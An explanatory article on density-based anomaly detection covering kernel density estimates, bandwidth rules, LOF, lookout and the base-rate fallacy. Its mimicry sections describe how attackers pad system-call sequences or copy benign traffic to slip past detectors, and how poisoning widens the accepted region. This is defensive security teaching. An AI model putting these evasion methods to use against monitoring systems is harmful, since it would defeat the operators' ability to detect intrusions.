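# Density-based anomaly detection and adversaries who imitate typical inputs

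## What does it mean to screen for atypical inputs, and what is mimicry?

Density-based anomaly detection lets an operator screen a large population for trouble without knowing in advance what the trouble looks like. The operator collects records of activity, estimates how common each kind is, and flags records that resemble few others. Banks use it on payments, engineers on sensor readings from machinery, and network administrators on traffic.

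Screening for atypical inputs has been used against intruders since at least a technical report that James P. Anderson wrote around 1980. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes Anderson's plan for catching a masquerader, someone who uses another person's account. The plan was to check audit logs for use outside normal hours, or for an abnormal frequency of use, volume of data or pattern of access. This requires no description of any particular attack, so it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. But an intruder who learns the account owner's habits and keeps to them leaves none of these signs.

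### From a profile to an alarm

A unit is the thing being screened, which may be one input, one account, one session or one window of traffic. A density-based detector handles each unit in three steps.

1. It measures a profile, a list of features that stands for the unit from then on. For an account these might be the number of requests per day and the share of them that arrive at night.
2. It estimates the density at that profile, which is how concentrated the population is around it.
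3. It compares the density with a threshold and flags the unit if the density is lower.

The profiles that pass the third step make up the accepted region. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes this as a natural way to detect anomalies, but notes that density is hard to estimate, especially when there are many features. A detector doesn't need the density everywhere, because it only has to determine whether a given profile lies in a sparsely populated area. Some methods learn the edge of the accepted region directly.

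*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examines a detector that applies the same steps to find doctored images. The detector uses the output of a neural network's last hidden layer as an image's profile, estimates the density at that profile from the training images with the same label, and reports the image as adversarial when the estimate falls below a chosen value.

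A simpler rule is to average all the profiles and flag any that lie far from the average. Kloft and Laskov study this rule, called the centroid detector, and note its wide use in computer security. It works when the population forms a single round cluster, but fails when the population is multimodal, meaning that common profiles form several separate clusters, or modes.

Suppose a service has two kinds of customer in equal numbers. Light users send a few requests during the day, and heavy users run large batch jobs overnight. Put volume and night-time share each on a scale from 0 to 100, and let every light user lie within 10 points of (15, 15) and every batch user within 10 points of (85, 85). The average profile is then (50, 50), and no customer is anywhere near it. An account that sends a middling volume spread evenly around the clock sits exactly on the average, so the centroid detector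 gives it the best score available, although it is unlike anyone. The real customers are all about 40 to 60 points away. To avoid flagging them, the operator has to accept everything within about 60 points of the centre, which takes in roughly 95% of the whole square, while the two clusters together fill about 6% of it. A density estimate would accept the two clusters and little else. (Kloft and Laskov point out that the centroid rule can also trace complicated shapes if it measures distance through a kernel, the device behind the estimators in the next section.)

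### Rare, harmful, and sent by an adversary

A low density shows only that few units have a similar profile, not that the unit does damage or that somebody hostile produced it. Zohrevand and Glässer (2019), in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, warn that for this reason a detector can be very accurate at finding anomalies and still be unreliable at finding malicious activity. They start from the statistician Hawkins's classic definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates so much "as to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". That mechanism could be a thief or, just as well, a new kind of customer.

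A translator might work from a language that almost no other customer uses and send a year's backlog in one night before a deadline. Her usage is unusual but harmless.

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) gives an example of the reverse case, from detectors that watch system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Most such detectors recorded which calls a program made but ignored the arguments. They therefore recorded the same "open" call when a program opened a shared code library to read it, which happens thousands of times a day across a system, and when an attacker opened the password file to change it. No density estimate based on those records can separate the two.

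Harmful inputs can also be common. Zohrevand and Glässer cite denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic to overwhelm it and can make up more than 30% of the records. Detectors that rely on rarity, however, do well when anomalies make up between 1% and 10%. If attacks resemble one another closely enough, they form a dense cluster, and density-based methods miss them.

Hostile origin also doesn't determine whether a unit is harmful in itself. A faulty script can cripple a service even when no adversary is involved. An adversary can also send junk that is harmless in itself, as in the "red herring" attacks that Kloft and Laskov mention, which aim only to set off false alarms until the operator gives up on the detector.

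### Why a 1% error rate can be far too high

At a given threshold, a detector's false positive rate is the share of benign units that it flags, and its detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial units that it flags. The share of flagged units that are adversarial depends on both rates and on how rare adversarial units are.

Take a service that receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and give its detector a false positive rate of 1% and a perfect detection rate. It flags all 100 malicious requests. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is 99,999 false alarms. About one alarm in a thousand is real. In general, if $p$ is the share of malicious units, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

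$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

When $p$ is 1 in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. People tend to look at the 1% and forget $p$, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection, using the example of a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and he expected that people would no longer care about the alarms by then. The detection rate matters much less. If it drops from 100% to 70% while the false positive rate is 1 in 100,000, the share of real alarms falls from about 66% to 58%. The false positive rate $f$ has more effect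 because it can be off by a factor of a thousand, while $d$ can't improve beyond 1.

His inputs were assumptions about a 1990s office, and the scale of the problem has grown since. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, redid the calculation to estimate how many analysts would be needed. His example is a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, screened packet by packet, with false positives on 0.37% of packets, close to the best rate in the literature. That produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, each shift would need about 37,000 analysts. These totals depend heavily on the unit screened, and Erbacher grants that screening whole sessions instead of packets would be less burdensome.

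He also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for different quantities. Some mean the false positive rate as defined above, others mean the share of alarms that are false, and several papers define it with a formula for the share of attacks that the detector misses. For the service with 10 million requests, the three quantities are 1%, 99.9% and 0% for the same detector on the same day. Readers need to check the formulas behind published figures before comparing them.

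Some researchers are less pessimistic and argue that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, though Erbacher notes that nobody has validated this. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which deals with attackers who misuse a system's own legitimate tools, reports far more false positives than expected. It still favours leaving the alarms for analysts to sift, because a stricter detector would miss more attacks. That is reasonable when there are few enough alarms, but the example above would require more than a thousand analysts on eight-hour shifts, each checking 12 alarms an hour. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that set a waiting time before the response, as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector pointless.

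The other way to reduce false alarms is to lower the density threshold. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the false positive rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000, so the accepted region has to contain 99.999% of benign requests, including the translator's backlog and most other unusual requests. Enlarging the region also gives an adversary more ways to avoid detection.

### Mimicry

Mimicry means shaping an adversarial unit so that its profile resembles those of benign units while the unit still serves the adversary's purpose. The second condition is needed because an attacker who behaves like an ordinary user in every respect does no damage, and so has not succeeded.

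Wagner and Soto worked out mimicry attacks against pH, a detector that learned the short sequences of system calls a program normally makes and counted the unfamiliar ones. If an attacker takes over a mail program and has it write to the password file, then open a network port and start a new process, the calls form sequences that no mail program normally produces, and pH detects them. A more careful attacker looks for a sequence that contains the harmful calls but that the detector still accepts. The attacker can change the sequence by padding it with calls that have no other effect, such as opening a file that doesn't exist or reading zero bytes from one that does. Wagner and Soto argue that nearly every system call can serve as padding. The finished sequence only has to fall in the region the detector accepts, even if the genuine program could never produce it, so a detector with a loose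 accepted region will accept imitations that aren't very good.

Padding has limits, though. *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (2014) studies this tactic against detectors that read low-level measurements from the processor. Idle instructions made malicious code look steadily more normal up to a point, after which further padding made it stand out again. *ProvAgent* (2026) concerns graphs that record which processes touched which files, where attackers attach harmless-looking structure to the malicious part. Its detector ties each process to the behaviour expected of its identity, so additions that don't fit that identity raise suspicion.

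How hard mimicry is depends a good deal on how varied normal behaviour is. *DÏoT* (2018), on household devices connected to the internet, argues that a device with a few fixed functions has a narrow range of normal traffic, so an attacker can hardly use it to flood a target or scan a network without leaving that range. The argument is plausible for a light bulb but applies poorly to a general-purpose service, because its legitimate customers use it in so many different ways.

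Whether mimicry works also depends on what the profile records. *IDSMorph* (2026) describes tests of a traffic detector against two kinds of imitation. The detector's performance fell by less than 2 points when the attacker copied the packet patterns of benign traffic, and by less than 3 when the attacker also copied how legitimate users had moved between services. However, the simulated sessions still differed from real ones over several steps, and the result covers only the imitation strategies tested. An attacker who reproduced every observed service access could leave the detector with no evidence of an attack.

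Mimicry is a form of evasion, in which the adversary changes his own input and leaves the detector as it is. In contamination, which security researchers usually call "poisoning", the adversary changes the detector by slipping units into the data from which it learns what is typical, until the accepted region covers what he plans to do. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates the two by timing in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. This distinction is less clear for a detector that keeps learning while in use, which a later section discusses.

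### How much the adversary knows

A claim that a detector catches imitators means little until it specifies what the imitators knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

- A zero-knowledge adversary is unaware of the detector. Any resemblance to benign units is accidental, or a by-product of some other aim.
- A limited-knowledge adversary knows what type of detector is in place and how the operator trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. He can build a substitute from similar data, practise on that, and hope that the result carries over.
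- A perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's internal parameters and can compute in advance whether a given unit will pass.

The last two are adaptive adversaries, since they shape their inputs in response to the detector. Carlini and Wagner treat the unaware adversary as the minimum test, which any detector should pass easily, and reason that if an attack with full information fails, one with less will fail too. NIST's similar categories of black-box, gray-box and white-box attackers don't match these levels exactly, because a black-box attacker may know that a detector exists and send it trial queries, which an unaware adversary has no reason to do.

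Security researchers generally assume that the attacker is well informed. Kloft and Laskov cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Wagner and Soto add that an attacker can in practice learn roughly what is normal on the target, because programs of the same version and configuration behave much alike everywhere. The attacker can study several similar machines and keep only the behaviour common to all of them. *DÏoT* emphasizes the effort this takes, since malware meant for many types of device would have to learn the normal behaviour of each.

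Observed attackers are sometimes much cruder. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods of the research literature. This is some evidence against planning only for the best-informed adversary, but the sample excluded any page that imitated a legitimate one well enough for the detector to classify it as legitimate with confidence.

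## How do kernel density and neighbour methods find atypical units?

Density methods measure how common a profile is by counting near matches in the records. Counting exact matches wouldn't work, because when features take values on a fine scale, almost every profile occurs exactly once, whether it is ordinary or bizarre. The methods differ mainly in how they define "near".

### A bump on every profile

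Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small smooth bump on every observed profile and averages the bumps. With a single feature, the estimated density at a profile $x$ is

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right).$$

The $x_i$ are the $n$ observed profiles. The kernel $K$ sets the shape of each bump, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. The kernel peaks at zero, so an observed profile close to $x$ adds a lot to the sum and one many bandwidths away adds almost nothing. The area under the kernel is 1, and dividing by $nh$ keeps the total area under the estimate at 1. The usual kernel is the normal curve, $K(u)=e^{-u^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and $h$ is then the standard deviation of each bump. Kulczycki, Franus and Charytanowicz (2024), in *A Quality Index for Detection of Atypical Elements (Outliers)*, note that the choice of kernel hardly matters in practice,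 but the bandwidth usually matters a great deal. With several features, each bump is a product of one-dimensional bumps, and the number of units needed for a good estimate grows quickly with the number of features (the next section covers this).

Suppose 100 units have one feature each. Fifty come from a normal distribution centred at 0 and fifty from one centred at 10, both with standard deviation 1. Another unit, the suspect, has a value of 5, in the empty gap between the two clusters. The bandwidth is 0.41, which suits clusters of this width.

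If the operator estimates the density from all 101 units, the sum includes the suspect's own kernel, which contributes $K(0)/(nh)$, or about 0.0096. The other hundred units together contribute about 0.000008, so more than 99.9% of the estimated density at the suspect comes from the suspect itself. The ratio of this estimate to the density at a cluster centre is about 0.05, when it should be about 0.00005.

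The remedy is to leave each unit out when scoring it:

$$\hat f_{-i}(x_i) = \frac{1}{(n-1)h}\sum_{j\neq i} K\!\left(\frac{x_i-x_j}{h}\right).$$

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests via Kernel Density Estimation* (2026) uses the same construction to test whether data fit a hypothesised distribution, again because removing the self-density term makes the assessment closer to one on fresh data. The self-density term distorts scores most for isolated units, which are the ones a detector is meant to find, and the distortion grows as the bandwidth $h$ shrinks. At a very small $h$, each unit's own bump dominates its score, so all units get nearly the same score.

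A unit that arrives after the operator has built the estimate isn't in the sum, so its score needs no correction. But the threshold does need correction if the operator sets it from scores that include each unit's own bump. Those scores are all too high, which makes the threshold too high, so more new benign units fall below it than the operator intended.

### Setting the threshold

To flag about 1% of benign units, the operator computes the leave-one-out density of every unit in the records, sorts the results, and puts the threshold at the value that 1% of them fall below. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, work on a logarithmic scale. They call the negative logarithm of a unit's density its surprisal and score the unit by the share of all units whose surprisal is at least as large. With a leave-one-out KDE this is

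$$s_i = -\log \hat f_{-i}(x_i), \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{\#\{j : s_j \ge s_i\}}{n},$$

and the detector flags the unit when $\hat p_i \le \alpha$, here 0.01. The score doesn't depend on where the low density occurs. A unit in a gap between clusters and a unit far outside all of them can get the same score.

The method uses only the order of the surprisals, so the density estimate can be quite wrong as long as it ranks the rarest units correctly. Hyndman and Frazier warn that a model with one peak, fitted to data with two, may get even this ranking wrong. They suggest computing surprisals under two or more plausible models and checking whether the same units have the highest surprisals in each.

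This method needs a lot of data when $\alpha$ is small. Hyndman and Frazier recommend that $n\alpha$, the expected number of units beyond the threshold, be at least 10, at which point the estimated tail probability still has a relative standard error of about 30%. For the false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 that the service in the previous section needed, that means a million benign units. With fewer, they fit a curve to the largest surprisals, say the top 10%, and extrapolate. The curve is the generalized Pareto distribution, which describes how values above a high level $u$ tail off in a wide range of cases:

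$$P(S > u + y \mid S > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\omega}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\omega$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. Extrapolation gets less reliable as the tail gets heavier.

Another drawback of setting the threshold at a quantile of the batch under examination is that the detector flags a fixed share of the points whether or not anything is wrong. In *Boundary Peeling*, Arafat, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on simulated data with no outliers. Six established methods flagged about 10% of the points because the software library required a share of outliers to be set in advance and its default was 10%.

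### One suspect between two clusters

Smoothing a normal cluster of variance 1 with normal bumps of width $h$ gives, on average, a normal curve of variance $1+h^2$. The expected density at 5, relative to that at a cluster centre, is therefore

$$\frac{2\,e^{-12.5/(1+h^2)}}{1+e^{-50/(1+h^2)}}.$$

The table shows this calculation for three bandwidths. Its last two columns give the density that 1% of ordinary units fall below, on the same relative scale, and whether a threshold at that density flags the suspect.

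| Bandwidth | Origin | Density at 5 | 1% threshold | Suspect flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | Silverman's rule on one cluster | 0.00005 | 0.06 | yes |
| 1.83 | Silverman's rule on the pooled data | 0.11 | 0.47 | yes |
| 4 | chosen by hand | 0.91 | 0.82 | no |

Silverman's rule is the standard shortcut for choosing a bandwidth. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives it as $1.06\,\hat\sigma\,n^{-1/5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the sample standard deviation and $n$ is the sample size. A more robust version replaces $\hat\sigma$ with the smaller of $\hat\sigma$ and the interquartile range divided by 1.34, and some users lower the factor to 0.9. With a factor of 0.9, a single cluster of 50 units with a spread of 1 gets a bandwidth of $0.9 \times 1 \times 50^{-1/5} = 0.41$.

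The standard deviation of all 100 units together is 5.1, nearly all of it due to the distance between the clusters. The rule therefore gives a bandwidth of $0.9 \times 5.1 \times 100^{-1/5} = 1.83$. (With the factor 1.06 it is 2.15, and the relative density at 5 is 0.22.) Including the interquartile range in the rule doesn't lower the bandwidth. The quartiles fall on the two cluster centres, so the range is 10 and the minimum is still the standard deviation.

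The formula behind the rule shows how large the mistake is. Sheather (2004) gives the bandwidth that minimises the approximate average squared error of the estimate as

$$h = \left[\frac{R(K)}{\mu_2(K)^2\,R(f'')}\right]^{1/5} n^{-1/5}.$$

$R(K)$ and $\mu_2(K)$ are constants of the kernel, and $R(f'')$ is the integral of the squared second derivative of the true density, which measures how sharply the density curves. The more it curves, the narrower the bumps have to be. $R(f'')$ is not known in advance, so Silverman's rule uses the value for a single normal curve with the same standard deviation as the data. For a standard deviation of 5.1, that value is about 1/3,450 of the value for a standard normal curve. The real population has two sharp peaks, and its $R(f'')$ is half that of a standard normal curve. The rule therefore underestimates $R(f'')$ by a factor of roughly 1,700, and the fifth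 root of 1,700 is 4.4, which is the ratio of 1.83 to 0.41.

The harm this does depends on the threshold. An operator who flags everything below 1% of the density at a cluster centre catches the suspect at a bandwidth of 0.41 but misses it at 1.83. With the quantile threshold he still catches it at 1.83, because wider bumps also flatten the scores of ordinary units and the threshold moves with them. But the margin shrinks from a factor of about 1,300 to a factor of about 4. The quantile threshold stops catching the suspect at a bandwidth of about 3.6, and above 4.9 the gap disappears from the estimate, leaving a single peak at 5 and making the suspect the most typical unit.

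A bandwidth can also be too small. With the cut-off still fixed at 1% of the central density, fewer than one of the 100 ordinary units falls below it on average at a bandwidth of 0.41. At 0.05 about 8 do, and at 0.01 more than 40. These units are not odd, but happen to lack a neighbour within a few bandwidths. A quantile threshold would hold the number of alarms steady, but as the bandwidth shrank, which ordinary units were flagged would depend increasingly on chance gaps in the sample.

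A common compromise is cross-validation, in which the analyst holds out part of the data, estimates the density from the rest, and picks the bandwidth that gives the held-out units the highest likelihood. Units must be held out here too, because if the density estimate at each unit included that unit's own bump, the likelihood would rise without limit as the bandwidth shrank to zero.

### When clusters differ in density

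A single bandwidth can serve two clusters of equal spread, but real clusters seldom have equal spread. Suppose the cluster at 0 shrinks to a standard deviation of 0.1, the one at 10 stays the same, and the suspect unit moves to 1. The suspect is now ten standard deviations from the centre of the tight cluster and far from the loose one. At a bandwidth of 0.41, however, the bumps of the tight cluster reach it and give it a density of about 0.029. In the loose cluster, the density drops below that level about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre, so about two of its 50 ordinary units look rarer than the suspect. A bandwidth of 0.04 would suit the tight cluster but break the loose one into fragments. *A Local Density-Based Approach for Local Outlier Detection* (2016) makes the general point that an estimate from the full data set can lose local differences in density and miss outliers that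 are unusual only relative to their surroundings.

**Adaptive bandwidths** let the width vary. In the sample-point version, each observed unit has a bump of its own width $h_i$:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{h_i}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h_i}\right).$$

A common way to adapt kernel widths is to fit an ordinary KDE, called the pilot, then narrow the kernels where the pilot density is high and widen them where it is low. *Seeking Spinning Subpopulations of Black Hole Binaries via Iterative Density Estimation* (2025) applies this method to astronomical data whose density varies by orders of magnitude, using cross-validation to choose both the overall bandwidth and how strongly the local widths respond to the pilot. The paper reports that the adaptive step was crucial for a stable estimate with little bias.

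Another method sets $h_i$ to the distance from unit $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose the 50 units of each cluster sit at evenly spaced percentiles of its normal curve, and $k$ is 5. The bumps in the tight cluster then shrink to widths between about 0.015 and 0.11, too narrow to reach the suspect, so its density falls to practically zero. The outermost unit of the loose cluster keeps a reasonable score because its neighbours have wide bumps.

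The balloon version instead sets the bandwidth according to the location being scored. Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel (2014), in *Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates*, prefer it, citing theoretical and experimental advantages when there are several features. Used alone, it would rate the suspect here as more typical than the outermost unit of the loose cluster. The suspect is far from everything, so it gets a wide bandwidth that takes in the whole tight cluster and yields a density of about 0.12, while the outermost unit gets about 0.04. Schubert and colleagues avoid this by comparing each unit's density with the densities of its neighbours, a step they take from the local outlier factor described below.

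**The nearest-neighbour distance** method works without bumps, by measuring how far each unit is from its $k$-th nearest neighbour and flagging the units with the largest distances. This amounts to estimating density, because if $k$ of the $n$ units lie within a distance $d$, the density with one feature is roughly $k/(2nd)$. The method works well in the original example, where the suspect is at 5 and its fifth neighbour is 3.4 away, compared with 1.1 for the outermost unit of either cluster. It fails in the uneven example because the fifth neighbour of the suspect at 1 is only 0.87 away, while that of the outermost ordinary unit in the loose cluster is 1.1 away, so the detector would flag the ordinary unit first.

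**The local outlier factor (LOF)** corrects this by judging each unit against its own neighbourhood. It takes four steps:

1. For every unit $p$, find $k\text{-dist}(p)$, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour.
2. For a unit $o$ and each of its $k$ nearest neighbours $p$, compute the reachability distance, $\max\{k\text{-dist}(p),\, d(o,p)\}$. This is the ordinary distance $d(o,p)$, except that it can't be smaller than the neighbour's own $k\text{-dist}$. The floor stops very small distances inside a dense cluster from making the scores erratic.
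3. Average these reachability distances over the $k$ neighbours and take the inverse. The result is the local reachability density, $\text{lrd}(o)$.
4. Divide the average local reachability density of the neighbours by that of the unit itself:

$$\text{LOF}(o) = \frac{\text{mean}_{p \in kNN(o)}\ \text{lrd}(p)}{\text{lrd}(o)}.$$

A LOF near 1 means the unit's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. In the uneven example, with $k$ again 5, the suspect and the outermost loose unit have nearly the same local reachability density, 1.21 and 1.17. But the suspect's neighbours average about 20 and the loose unit's about 2.5, so the suspect gets a LOF of about 17 and the loose unit about 2.

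Schubert and colleagues show that LOF is closely related to KDE, but with a harmonic mean in place of the ordinary one and a kernel proportional to one over the distance. This kernel has infinite area, so the result isn't a proper density, and they call the construction a heuristic with little theoretical support. Their own method computes a standard KDE and then measures how many standard deviations a unit's density lies below that of its neighbours. It averages this score over a range of values of $k$, since a single good $k$ is hard to choose.

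Hyndman and Frazier's experiments show how much $k$ can matter. They drew 990 units from two normal clusters centred at −4 and 4, and added 10 anomalies close to 0. With $k$ at 50, LOF found about 51% of the anomalies, averaged over 500 runs. With $k$ at 5 or 10, it found almost none in a preliminary run, because the ten anomalies were one another's nearest neighbours and looked like a small cluster. A rule based on distance from the median found none, failing in the same way as the centroid detector. Surprisals from a fitted model of two normal clusters found 87% with a quantile threshold and 96% with the generalized Pareto tail. The comparison somewhat favours the surprisal method, because its model had the right number of clusters and the right shape. The result for small $k$ is the more worrying one for a screening service, since an adversary with a handful of similar accounts produces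 such a group without intending to.

### Learning the boundary directly

The one-class support vector machine learns the edge of the accepted region without estimating a density first. Its rule, as Arafat and colleagues set it out, accepts a profile $x$ when

$$\sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x) \ge \rho,$$

where $K(x_i,x)$ is a bump centred on the training unit $x_i$. The training procedure chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ to minimise $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_jK(x_i,x_j)$, subject to the weights adding up to 1 and none of them exceeding $1/(\nu n)$. The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, is an upper limit on the share of training units left outside the accepted region.

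If all the weights were equal, the left side would be a KDE up to a constant factor and $\rho$ would be a density threshold. Training instead gives most interior units zero weight and keeps those on or beyond the edge, called support vectors. This reduces storage and computation, but the detector still needs a kernel width, and one that is too large fills the gap between two clusters, just as in a KDE. *Interpreting Outliers* (2017) adds that the method assumes units in high-density regions are normal and can lose detection power when they are not.

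Arafat and colleagues build on these boundaries by repeatedly fitting one and removing its support vectors, then averaging each unit's distance from all the boundaries. An earlier method used this peeling only to find one centre and scored units by their distance from it. On simulated data with two non-normal clusters, the earlier method often ranked outliers no better than chance, while LOF, nearest-neighbour distance and the new method ranked nearly all of them correctly. But the test was easy, because the outliers were scattered uniformly over a wide range in each of 100 features, so hardly any can have landed near a cluster.

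### Choosing the bandwidth for detection

Sheather's formula and cross-validation are both designed to estimate the whole density accurately. Detection requires accuracy only where the density is low, and errors there hardly affect the total squared error. Several recent methods therefore choose the bandwidth specifically for detection.

Kulczycki and colleagues propose an index of how sharply a detector separates flagged units from accepted ones. They add up the estimated densities of the flagged units and divide by the sum for the same number of accepted units, using those with the lowest densities. A small ratio means that density drops clearly at the threshold. Analysts can use the index to choose what share of units to flag, between 1% and 30%, and to tune the bandwidth. On income and suicide figures for 36 European countries, the best bandwidth by this index was 7.1 times the one that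 minimises squared error, and the number of flagged records fell from 82 to 39.

The paper describes the sharper division as easier to interpret, but those records have no labels to show whether it is more correct. A wide bandwidth that removes noise in one data set can erase a gap in another. In the example with the suspect at 5, seven times the bandwidth for one cluster is 2.9, and a 1% quantile threshold still catches the suspect. Seven times the pooled bandwidth is 13, which makes 5 the most typical place in the population.

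The lookout algorithm sets the bandwidth from the spacing of the data. *Leave-one-out Kernel Density Estimates for Outlier Detection* (Kandanaarachchi and Hyndman, 2021) introduced it to choose a bandwidth suited to outlier detection without user input. *When lookout sees crackle* (Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner, March 2026) revised the algorithm and supplied theory for it.

If a ball grows around each of the $n$ observed profiles, there are at first $n$ separate pieces. Pieces merge when their balls touch, and after $n-1$ merges everything is connected. Topologists call the sizes at which pieces merge "Rips death diameters", since one separate piece disappears each time. With a single feature, these are the gaps between successive units. The example with the suspect at 5 has 100 gaps. Of these, 98 are inside a cluster and are typically no more than about 0.5, while the two that join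 the suspect to the clusters are each more than 2.5.

The original lookout sorted the diameters, found the largest jump, and used the value just below it. Anomalies can shift that jump, so the revised version instead uses a high quantile of the diameters, 0.98 by default. Both choices depend on the spacing within clusters, which Silverman's rule does not use. But by default the revised version first rescales the data by their overall spread, and it uses the diameter as the kernel's variance, so the kernel's width is the square root of the diameter. Together, these two steps make the bandwidth depend partly on the distance between clusters again. If the chosen diameter is 0.45, the width without rescaling is about 0.67 and the suspect's relative density is 0.0004. Dividing the data by a spread of about 5 first raises the width to roughly 1.5 on the original scale and the relative density to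 about 0.045.

To set the threshold, lookout fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest 10% of the surprisals. The density estimates used here include each unit's own bump, so no density can fall below a fixed floor and no surprisal can exceed a fixed ceiling. The revised version therefore restricts $\xi$ to zero or below, since a positive value would imply an unbounded tail, and this makes the fit more stable. The method then computes each unit's leave-one-out surprisal and flags the unit if the fitted tail gives a probability below 0.001. Removing an isolated unit's own bump raises its surprisal sharply, often above any value the fitted tail allows.

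Hyndman and colleagues prove that with any fixed quantile strictly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error of the density estimate goes to zero as the sample grows, provided that the true density is reasonably smooth. The theorem assumes independent units from one distribution, and it doesn't guarantee a detection rate. They also construct a heavy-tailed distribution with three or more features for which, however large the sample, there is a more than one in four chance that some diameters near the top of the list fail to shrink. They suspect that the original choice of bandwidth fails on such data, but don't prove it. By the rates they report, lookout's bandwidth matches the best possible convergence rate only with four features, which they accept because they are interested in the tails.

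The test results are mixed but mostly favour the revision:

- With 500 ordinary units from a skewed distribution and 10 anomalies from a more spread-out one, the revised version did better on average at every setting.
- With 1,000 normal units and 10 anomalies that moved gradually away from them, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable.
- When the anomalies formed a ring just outside a normal cluster, the revised version detected more of them, with significant differences at smaller sample sizes.
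- When they lay just beyond the edge of a skewed cluster, the original did slightly better at the largest sample sizes.

In a demonstration with two clusters and anomalies placed between them, both versions found the anomalies but also raised false alarms, and the revised version raised more. In another with three clusters, the revised version flagged ten ordinary units, while the original flagged four. Real data on eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser also have two modes, since short eruptions precede short waits and long eruptions precede long ones. On these data, the revised version flagged more of the points in sparse regions and did not flag some points near the main clusters that the original had flagged. The eruptions have no anomaly labels, so the judgement that this is an improvement is based on looking at the plot.

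Hyndman and colleagues describe the revised version as competitive with four other detectors. They report good results with up to about 20 features, but warn that the method doesn't suit time-ordered data unless the data is prepared first. That would include most logs of account activity.

The older rule is still the easy choice. Hyndman's *kde_bandwidth*, which documents a function for the statistical language R, lists lookout's bandwidth as one of four options. The default is a robust version of the older rule, which assumes a single normal curve.

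## How does the number of features limit density estimation?

The examples so far had one or two features. A real profile may have dozens, and a small colour image has thousands of pixel values. Each added feature is another chance to notice something odd, but it also spreads the same records over a larger space, and a density estimate needs records that lie close together.

### What an extra feature costs

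A KDE makes two kinds of error. Wide bumps blur the density, which adds a squared error of order $h^4$ if the density is smooth. Narrow bumps leave each estimate resting on a handful of units, which adds a variance of order $1/(nh^d)$, where $d$ is the number of features. The $d$ appears because a neighbourhood of width $h$ has a volume proportional to $h^d$. A set of lecture notes, Carnegie Mellon University's *Density Estimation*, balances the two errors by making $h$ proportional to $n^{-1/(4+d)}$. The mean squared error is then of order

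$$n^{-4/(4+d)}.$$

To cut this error to a tenth, an operator needs about 18 times as many units with one feature, about 3,200 times as many with ten, and a million times as many with twenty. The notes also state a theorem that no other estimator achieves a faster rate across all densities of this smoothness. Switching methods therefore doesn't help unless the operator assumes more about the population.

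*The curse of dimensionality*, named after the usual term for this problem, converts the rate into sample sizes. To match the error bound that 100 units give with one feature, an operator needs about 600 units with three features and 63,096 with eight. These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that the constants in front of the rate are the same for every $d$.

A calculation for one particular density avoids that assumption. The best-known example is a table in Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation. It gives the number of units needed to estimate the density at the centre of a standard normal distribution with a relative mean squared error below 0.1. With normal bumps, the relative error works out exactly as

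$$\left[1-(1+h^2)^{-d/2}\right]^2+\frac{1}{n}\left[h^{-d}(2+h^2)^{-d/2}-(1+h^2)^{-d}\right].$$

Choosing the best $h$ for each $d$ gives these sample sizes:

| Features | Units needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 67 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 10 | about 842,000 |
| 20 | about 19 trillion |

The standard is fairly lenient. A relative mean squared error of 0.1 means the estimate is typically off by about a third of the true value. The standard also applies only at the point of highest density, whereas a detector depends on estimates near its threshold, where the density is lower.

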